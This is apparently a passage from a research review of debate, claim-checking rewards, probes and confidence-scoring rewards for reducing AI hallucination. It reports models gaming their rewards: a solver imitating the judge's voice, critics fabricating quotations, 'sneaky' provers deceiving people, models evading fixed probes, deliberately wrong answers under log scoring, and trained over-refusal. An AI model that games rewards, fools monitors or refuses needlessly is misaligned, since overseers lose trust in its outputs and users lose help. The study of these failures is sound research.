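Khan and colleagues tested whether truth is easier to defend by running a tournament in which 20 versions of their debaters argued both sides of the same questions. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill. But when the researchers made consultants, which argue without an opponent, more persuasive, those with wrong answers gained more. The advantage of truth therefore isn't fixed, and seems to depend on having an opponent. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*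 suggests that belief also matters, since its debaters were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already favored. That could help the truth only where the model's own view is correct.

### Debates in which the judge has the same information

An opponent is especially useful when the judge cannot read the story, because each new quotation gives the judge information they could not otherwise get. People who consult an assistant can usually search for sources themselves, but may lack the expertise to evaluate them. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tested debate on math, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these problems, and did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

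Two later studies tested people without using a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or a consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and 507 people took part across all conditions.

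| Subject | Right before → after debate | Right before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In both studies, debate helped and consultancy did not. In the COVID-19 study, the accuracy of participants who held mainstream views fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent when a lone consultant disagreed with them.

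Carro and colleagues' 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group began well below the 50 percent that guessing would give and ended only modestly above it. The group may have started so low because the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each subject. Participants' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. Among those who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate, 75 percent were right, but only 28 percent of judgments were that confident. Both studies measured the judges' choices, not the accuracy of what the debaters told them, so they can't show whether having an opponent made debaters invent fewer facts.

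Replacing human judges with models gave mixed results. When no beliefs were planted in the models beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both debate and consultancy, though its decline after debate could be due to chance. A developer who replaces human judges with a cheaper model could therefore lose the benefit of debate.

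In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict when a model judge will benefit from debate. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The comparison was fairer to consultancy than in most studies, because the solver argued for its own answer rather than one the researchers had assigned. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites criticism that the usual version of consultancy forces consultants to lie.

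Debate improved the judge's score in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In those pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and they treated its objection as evidence in itself.

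With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these conditions from the models' general ability. Their June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds math problems and describes the condition more simply, as a judge above some threshold of capability. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and one independent objection provided nearly all the benefit.

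### Training against a critic

The most direct test of whether an opponent protects a training signal is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition math. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, supplied the reward by voting eight times on whether each solution was right. In the debate version, the Flash model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

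Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to write comments in the judge's voice, as though the judge had already accepted the solution, and did this in about 90 percent of its answers by 30 percent of the way through training. With a critic, the judge remained much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model rewarded directly from the answer key.

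The same study provides some evidence that models can earn rewards more easily by being correct. In one test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions convinced the judge more easily. This happened even without a critic, so correct math solutions seem to be more persuasive in themselves. But a judge can check much of a math solution just by reading it, which isn't true of an invented medical trial. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive falsehoods may be much harder for a judge to detect on subjects without verifiable answers.

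### When the critic invents things too

A critic can also win by making things up. Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic for every vote against a solution, even a correct one. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct work, but late in training it rarely conceded anything. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the judge was easily swayed, and the critic began fabricating quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem.

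This is another case of fabricated specificity, this time produced by the part of the system meant to prevent it. The judge had the solution and could have checked the quotations against it, so giving a judge the source is evidently not enough if the judge doesn't use it.

When the solver could reply to the critic, the weakened judge went back to examining the math, and its accuracy nearly matched what the standard judge had achieved without a reply. This differs from Elasky and colleagues' finding that later rounds add nothing, perhaps because their critic was not trained to win and so needed less correction. The solver wasn't entirely honest in its replies either, using capital letters and making accusations against the critic.

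Another weakness was that, in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They also cite a study by Wells and others in which solvers became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. A developer might accept that result, but only if they wanted better solutions and didn't care whether the criticism was honest.

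### Arguments too tangled to refute

An honest opponent can lose even when the judge checks everything, if the error is too hard to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that an enormous number is prime, and divides this into thousands of smaller claims, each that a certain range contains no factor. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, so the opponent knows that at least one of the smaller claims is false. But no known efficient method can find which one, and the debater who made the argument may not know either.

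A political argument with 30 statistics could cause similar trouble, because the opponent might suspect several of them but run out of time or words before finding the false one. The proposed remedy has the opponent estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to work it out. Guan and Hou implemented this with reinforcement learning in *When Debate Fails*, and report that the incentives went wrong even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

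### Training models to give checkable explanations

Prover-verifier games are meant to make errors easier to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math. A large model, the prover, had to write convincing solutions that were correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. The researchers then trained the prover against the improved verifier and repeated the cycle.

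Unlike ordinary approval, the prover's reward is always higher for a solution that fits the prover's role than for one that doesn't, however convincing each is. In the helpful role, a persuasive wrong answer therefore scores below an unpersuasive right one. Persuasiveness only decides between two right answers, where it encourages the model to write explanations the verifier can follow.

As training progressed, people working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. They became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, whose errors had grown subtler, so the training also made the prover better at deceiving people.

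A prover rewarded only for correct answers got more of them right than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions harder to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid it, in which one model finds the answer and another rewrites the solution so that it is easy to check.

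Unlike debate, Kirchner and colleagues' method needs an answer key during training. The key covers only the final answer, so a solution could contain a false statement along the way and still count as correct. Models in Jones and colleagues' experiments made a similar error when they argued for the right answer but got a detail wrong. In a math problem, such a slip will often spoil the result and lower the reward, but an invented citation in an essay usually leaves the conclusion unchanged, so a reward based on the conclusion alone would not penalize it.

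## Rewarding claims that have been checked

A reward can also depend on every claim in an answer, so that an invented citation lowers the reward even when the conclusion is right. To calculate this reward, a language model splits the answer into short statements that can each be true or false. A search engine or document index retrieves passages about each statement, and a second model, the checker, labels the statement supported or unsupported. A formula combines the labels into one score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

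The answer with the invented walking trial would split into about six claims: that walking lowers blood pressure, that a 2019 trial measured the drop, and the trial's size, daily walking time, length and result. Only the first would have support, so the answer would score 17 percent. The honest answer would score 100 percent because both of its claims would have support: that walking usually lowers blood pressure somewhat, and that the amount varies between people.

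*FActScore* (2023) introduced this version of claim accuracy as "factual precision". This measure ignores how much an answer leaves out. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues used such scores to pair a model's more accurate answers with less accurate ones, then trained the model to prefer the more accurate answers. Lin and colleagues later did the same in part of FLAME. Another early checker, SAFE, looked claims up with Google. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE's developers used it with a measure called F1@K, which also accounts for how many facts an answer contains.

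### How the formula can reward guessing

Suppose answer A makes 20 claims, 14 of them true, and answer B makes 5, all true. If S is the number of supported claims, T the total, and K the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer, then

precision = S / T

recall = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 1.00 |
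| F1@K with K = 20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| F1@K with K = 5 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| True claims minus three times false claims | −4 | 5 |
| 1 if there are no errors, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

With K at 20, the answer with six errors wins, even though the checker caught all six. As long as an answer has fewer than K supported claims, F1@K equals 2S/(T + K), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is above S/(T + K), which is half the current score. For answer B, that threshold is only 20 percent. This incentive to guess comes from the formula, so better detection can't remove it.

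The other formulas are stricter. Subtracting three points for each false claim makes a claim worth adding only if its chance of being true is above 75 percent, the same threshold as Kalai and colleagues' rule with a 3-point penalty. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. Under the all-or-nothing score, adding a claim can only lower the chance of earning the reward. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, that chance is 77 percent for an answer with 5 claims and 36 percent for one with 20.

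*FactAlign* (2024) trained models with a very high K. It used F1@100 and labeled an answer desirable if it scored above the model's own average. If an answer has 50 claims and 40 are true, adding another claim raises its expected score as long as that claim has more than a 27 percent chance of being true. K also has a large effect on published results. In figures that *HalluLens* quotes for older models, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178.

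### Combining accuracy, detail and relevance

Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that has three parts:

reward = S / (T + 1) + u log(1 + S) + vW

The first part is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The numbers u and v are weights. The checker, a faster version of VeriScore, looked up each claim with Google and took under five seconds per answer instead of about two minutes.

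The table gives averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o, acting as a separate judge, compared each trained model's answers with the original's.

| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (u = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
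| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (u = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with precision and relevance is the team's main result. Its error rate fell from 55.0 to 31.9 percent, and although its answers contained fewer claims (about 40 instead of 46), more of them were true. The most accurate version, in the third row, was the least useful because it filled its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with a disclaimer that it had few details, followed by a list of correct facts about immigration law.

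Rewarding detail can increase unsupported claims even when a checker examines every claim. In the last row, raising the weight on detail from zero to 0.1 increased unsupported claims from 10.8 to 17.0 per answer. The original model still made more errors than either version.

These gains need independent confirmation. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reran this method and four others on a common set of tests, and found almost no significant improvement over a model without such training. But its version of this method used only a tenth of the original training, so the result is weak evidence about the full procedure. Xilun Chen and colleagues also did not have people check their results, and more than half of their trained model's claims in biographies were still unsupported.

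### Rewarding answers with no errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used an all-or-nothing reward. A checker compared the whole answer with retrieved web pages and scored the answer 1 if it found no contradictions and 0 otherwise. The team also trained the same starting model, Qwen3-8B, with two other rewards: a VeriScore rating of the answer's claims and a language model's rating of the answer's overall quality.

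| Reward | Errors in biographies | Errors on other topics | Score on a test of general helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward lowered the average error rate from 61.9 to 37.5 percent, and the model stayed nearly as helpful. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The average biography therefore had about 16 fewer false claims.

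The overall-quality reward is directly relevant to the approval theory because it resembles ordinary approval. It raised the error rate on both kinds of request, and it raised a smaller model's average error rate from 66.2 to 68.1 percent. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale. This experiment is better evidence than a comparison between two commercial models because the starting model was the same in every run.

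The increases are small, though, and the ratings came from a model instead of people. On short factual questions, the same reward reduced errors from 60.6 to 58.4 percent. Tong Chen and colleagues don't report how many claims the model made after this training, so its biographies may have become longer, or stayed the same length with more mistakes.

When the checker has access to the complete source, the improvement can be much larger. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about people's online behavior using compressed versions of long records. In training, the reward was based on comparing each answer with the full record. Fabrication fell from 33.5 to 4.5 percent on 1,000 test questions, while completeness stayed near 91.5 percent. The auditor in Wei and colleagues' courtroom also had all the evidence, but the penalty for inventing evidence competed with a reward for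 persuasion. Checking claims against a closed record is easier than checking them against the open web, because anything missing from the record is unsupported by definition.

### Reading the model's own doubt

Checking every claim with a search engine is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead used probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. They trained probes on the activity of Gemma 3 12B to predict which of its claims Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, would label unsupported. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and that score formed the main part of the reward.

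The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent, but most of that reduction depends on keeping the probes switched on. Only 10 points came from the trained model making fewer mistakes in its ordinary answers. Inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for the other 13. With the same probes and inserted corrections but no training, the original Gemma's hallucinations fell by roughly 30 percent.

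The trained model's ordinary answers were about as detailed and useful as the original model's. They contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini picked them over the original's 50.9 percent of the time. Inserting corrections reduced the average to 59.1 claims. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

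The probes missed 44 percent of the hallucinations in this setup, and the model failed to fix or properly retract 42 percent of the ones they caught. A probe also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. It can detect false claims only if they leave some trace inside the model, such as uncertainty, so it should work worst on errors the model has learned as facts.

Training can also teach a model to fool the probe. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by reading the reward from a frozen copy of the original Gemma, whose internal activity the training couldn't change. Probes that read the model being trained are more vulnerable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models easily evade a fixed probe but become more honest when researchers keep updating it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports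 that refitting a degraded probe restored its ability to detect the behavior.

### Saying less, or saying the obvious

The simplest way for a model to avoid false claims is to make very few claims. One method in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* had the highest precision on biographies because it answered in a single sentence, with 0.4 supported claims on average. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its training method tended to shorten long answers. When Tong Chen and colleagues used a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, their all-or-nothing reward produced brief, uninformative answers, but tripling the penalty prevented this.

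Other researchers add a separate reward for usefulness. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model earns points for matching a checklist of facts and for general quality, but loses points for excessive length. This combination discourages both padding and one-line answers. The quality score comes from a reward model trained on preferences, so approval again affects training.

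A model can write long answers with few errors by filling them with claims that are almost certain to be true. A biography could say that its subject was born, had parents and had a career, then repeat this in different words. *Core* (2024) identified trivial claims and repetition as two dominant ways to raise precision, and proposed counting only informative claims that don't repeat one another. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) gives more weight to claims that answer the question, so a wrong answer surrounded by correct background scores badly.

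True but irrelevant claims are common even in answers from methods designed to prevent them. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found them in about two fifths of the answers from each tested method that still produced long answers. Filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points, but this probably overstates the problem because the filter was right about only 55 percent of the claims it removed.

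### Misleading with supported claims

Paltering is harder to address because every claim in a misleading answer can be true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) built misleading texts by reordering accurate statements. Suppose a company's profits fell in March and its director resigned in April. Describing the resignation first suggests that it caused the fall in profits, but a checker that examines each sentence separately will find nothing wrong.

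Checking the order of events would catch that case but not a misleading omission. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, explains that these methods are limited because a claim can follow logically from its evidence and still mislead when readers infer more than the evidence supports. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure of belief misalignment could detect paltering (misleading with true statements) but can miss invented facts, so a developer would need to check both the claims and the impression they create.

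### When the checker is wrong

A checker that accepts false claims rewards invention, and one that rejects true claims teaches the model to leave out facts that are hard to confirm. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two researchers reviewed 300 decisions by the checker VeriScore. Where both reviewers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. In a sample split evenly between accepted and rejected claims, those rates would mean that it catches about 96 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects about 27 percent of supported ones.

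*NewsBench* (2026), which tests answers about the news, also found that the checker rejected too many claims. But human judgment is also imperfect. The benchmark's experts agreed only moderately with one another, and a second review of more than 200 claims that experts had accepted and the checker had rejected found a real error or a meaningful ambiguity in 60 percent of them. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. In one dataset that *DeepFact* (2026) examined, 32 of 36 disagreements between checker and benchmark probably came from errors or ambiguity in the benchmark's labels.

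Training makes a checker's errors more serious because the model learns to produce answers that the checker misjudges. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could calculate the true score exactly. When the checker was too lenient, the model learned to pad its answers. The checker's score reached 0.94 out of 1, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

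A better checker reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak checker, which agreed with a panel of stronger models 76 to 82 percent of the time, with one that agreed 92 percent of the time. Training with the better one led to less exploitation, but the panel still rejected some of the newly rewarded material throughout training. Invented figures may be the easiest claims to guard against where official records exist. *SoK* describes a system that compares financial claims with company filings and tests the arithmetic with a logic program. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other checkers accepted between 6 and 92.

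### Claims no source covers

A checker may also find no evidence for or against a claim. VeriScore labels such claims unsupported, so a true fact from an obscure book can count the same as an invented one. The score therefore depends heavily on which source the checker uses. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* replaced web search with each person's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points, a larger change than any training method had produced.

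The all-or-nothing reward does the opposite and penalizes only contradictions. The invented walking trial would probably pass, because no web page contradicts it. But the model still improved greatly in the team's final tests, which counted unsupported claims as errors, so it apparently didn't learn to exploit this gap. It may have had little chance to, because Tong Chen and colleagues discarded training questions for which they found fewer than three relevant pages. That would have removed many of the obscure topics where contradictions are hardest to find. A model trained this way might behave differently when asked about a rare disease.

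*Thomson* (2026) makes the model supply evidence for its claims. In its training for research reports, the checker compares each claim only with the sources cited in the same paragraph, and marks claims in a paragraph without citations as uncited. A claim can also pass if it follows from others that the checker has already verified. This makes an unsupported figure easy to spot, but only if the checker opens the cited source and confirms that it exists.

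Giving a model credit for admitting that it doesn't know is another response to missing evidence.

### Error rates in recent models

The largest companies' models now make far fewer factual errors than the small models in these experiments, at least when they can search the web. In August 2025, OpenAI published error rates for answers to real ChatGPT requests with browsing turned on. GPT-4o got 12.9 percent of its claims wrong, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 got 4.5 percent wrong. That works out to about one false claim per GPT-4o answer and one for every three GPT-5 answers. GPT-5 also made slightly more correct claims per answer, 7.2 against 6.8, so it hadn't become more accurate by saying less. OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model, got 12.7 percent wrong, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

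OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company briefly changed these figures to 2 and 9.4 percent, then restored the originals. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details of the test and omitted the number of questions. In the card, OpenAI says it tested Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, and warns that error rates on these difficult cases are much higher than in normal use. Comparing Astra's 4.2 percent with GPT-5's 4.5 percent therefore can't show whether progress has slowed.

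Results on other tests vary widely. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 12.1 percent of the model's answers on a multilingual test of factual knowledge were wrong and 55.2 percent were "unsure." If the rest were right, the model was wrong on about 27 percent of the questions it tried to answer. In a 2025 comparison cited by *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. The 2026 models that invented references in about a third of biomedical answers had no search tool, which probably explains much of the difference.

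These rates show that a company can greatly reduce false claims without making its answers less detailed. If OpenAI still trains on users' approval, as it did in 2025, they also show that such training doesn't always lead to a high error rate. But they don't show whether training on approval adds to the remaining errors. Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed both the pretraining data and the grading used in reinforcement learning, and either change could have improved accuracy enough to hide a harmful effect of approval. The rates also count invented details together with outdated figures and mistakes copied from web pages.

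## Rewarding stated confidence, abstention and later outcomes

Most fact-checking rewards give a wrong guess the same score whether the model called it a guess or a fact. Developers can also change how much a model gains from sounding sure by basing the reward on its stated confidence, on whether it declines to answer, or on what later happens to people who took its advice.

### Scoring the stated confidence

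Statisticians have long graded weather forecasters with proper scoring rules, which give the best average score to a forecaster who reports probabilities honestly. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added this score to reinforcement learning and called the method RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

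c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term penalizes misstated confidence and is zero only when q equals p. The remaining p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is correct.

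Suppose the model's answer has a 0.3 chance of being correct. The model earns −0.27 on average if it states a confidence of 0.9, and 0.09 if it states 0.3. Any stated confidence above 0.6 gives a negative average reward. If the reward counted only correctness, the model would earn 0.3 on average whatever confidence it stated, so the reward would not discourage exaggeration.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

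| Tested on | Training | Correct answers | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training | None | 39.7% | 53 |
| Questions like those in training | Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 |
| Questions like those in training | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 |
| Six other sets of questions | None | 53.3% | 40 |
| Six other sets of questions | Correctness only | 53.9% | 46 |
| Six other sets of questions | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 |

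RLCR nearly closed the gap on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one point. In a separate math experiment, it reduced the gap from 26 to 10 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from prompting. When the team asked the model trained on correctness to discuss its uncertainty, the gap fell only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model had a gap of 9 points even without doing so.

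The gap of 21 points on other questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. A small gap doesn't guarantee that confidence scores help a reader spot errors, since a model could achieve one by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. On the familiar questions, the RLCR model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

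*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* derives the same kind of reward by averaging the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues over many thresholds. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

### Rules that make failure profitable

Some proper scoring rules, when combined with a reward for correctness, can favor wrong answers over a model's best guess. A common alternative to the Brier score gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Suppose a right answer also earns 1 point. A best guess with a 30 percent chance of being right, stated with 30 percent confidence, then earns about −0.31 on average, while a clearly wrong answer stated with confidence near zero earns almost 0. The wrong answer scores higher whenever the best guess has less than about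 a 65 percent chance of being right.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this behavior in practice in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They compared several rewards by training the small model Qwen 2.5 3B on questions similar to those used for RLCR.

| Reward | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
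| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with twice the confidence penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the logarithmic rule | 20.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell furthest below that of correctness-only training on hard questions, where, according to the theory, failing on purpose increases the reward most. On one set of math problems, training with the last two rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero.

By the end of such training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is better for a reader than a made-up date. But these rewards give the same score to "Unknown" and to a deliberately false date with a confidence of 0, so they don't favor the honest reply. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic rule more safely by scoring only the confidence the model states in an answer it has already given.

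### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Even a perfectly calibrated model may answer every question, so a reader may see an invented date with "10 percent" beside it. In *TruthRL*, Zhepei Wei, Xiao Yang and colleagues (2025) instead gave the model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess then raises the expected reward only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is the threshold rule with a threshold of 50 percent.

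The training algorithm generates several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions have above-average rewards, so training makes them more likely. If most of the answers are right, an abstention has a below-average reward and becomes less likely. If wrong answers and abstentions both received a reward of −1, training would no longer favor abstentions in the first case.

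The table shows averages over four sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B. In half of the tests, the model also received documents that might contain the answer.

| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Right or not | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| No | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
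| Yes | Right or not | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the model had no documents, training it on correctness alone increased errors by about 10 points, because it stopped declining to answer. No human rated the answers, so this supports the view that scoring on correctness can by itself encourage models to invent facts.

The three-way reward greatly reduced errors but also led to fewer right answers. With documents, the model trained with it declined about 37 of every 100 questions, and the model that always answered got about 8 more right. So roughly one in five refusals replaced a right answer. Without documents, the share was about one in eight. These are estimates, since they compare two separately trained models.

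The cost also depends on the reward for declining. On one set of questions with documents, Zhepei Wei and colleagues tried three values.

| Reward for declining | Guess if the chance of being right is above | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

Moving from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. The next step reduced errors by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points.

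Other methods can produce far more needless refusals. The team fine-tuned the same model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. That model then declined 91.3 percent of grade-school math problems, although the original had solved 83.0 percent of them. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6 percent and declined 2.7 percent. When a simple rule-based program graded the answers during training, however, the model learned to decline almost everything and got no questions right, probably because the program often rejected correct answers.

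Ordinary RLHF, which the study included as a comparison, raised Llama's average error rate from 53.1 to 57.8 percent without documents but lowered it from 54.1 to 49.6 percent with them. Qwen2.5-7B's error rate moved in the same directions, but only by about one point each time. This fits the prediction that training on preferences encourages invention mainly when a model lacks the facts, but the effects are much smaller than those of the three-way reward.

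### Expressing doubt in long answers

A model that refuses to answer a question also withholds what it does know. For example, a model that can't recall a particular trial may still know that walking lowers blood pressure. In a long answer, each doubtful detail needs its own statement of confidence, or wording general enough that it is unlikely to be wrong.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, let the model choose the wording and rewarded its effect on a reader. They first had a model summarize many sampled answers to the same request, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the summaries. In the reinforcement learning that followed, Llama wrote a paragraph about the topic of a trivia question. A simulated reader, relying on the paragraph, then gave a probability to each possible answer. Leaving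 out technical additions, the reward was

ln(probability the reader gave to the correct answer)

Suppose the model is sure that a bridge opened in the 1990s but has only a 30 percent chance of naming the right year. If it states a year as fact and the reader becomes 99 percent sure of it, the average reward is about −4.8, assuming the reader spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over the other nine years. If the model writes only "in the 1990s" and the reader treats all ten years as equally likely, the reward rises to −2.3. If the model names a year with "30 percent confidence" and adds that the bridge certainly opened in the 1990s, the average reward is slightly higher, at about −2.1.

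Like rewards for persuasion, the reward Band and colleagues used depends on what a reader believes after reading, but they compared that belief with an answer key. They also tested the trained model with human readers, whose results closely matched those of simulated readers. Readers' forecasts were much better calibrated with this model's paragraphs than with those of a model trained for accuracy, and about as accurate or better.

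The method also improved calibration in biographies without further training, though some confident inventions remained. In a paragraph about Rory Byrne, a Formula 1 car designer, the model gave 75 percent confidence to jobs at Ferrari and McLaren and expressed uncertainty about his birthplace. But it gave 90 percent confidence to a list of design awards that included the Loeb Award, a prize for business journalism.

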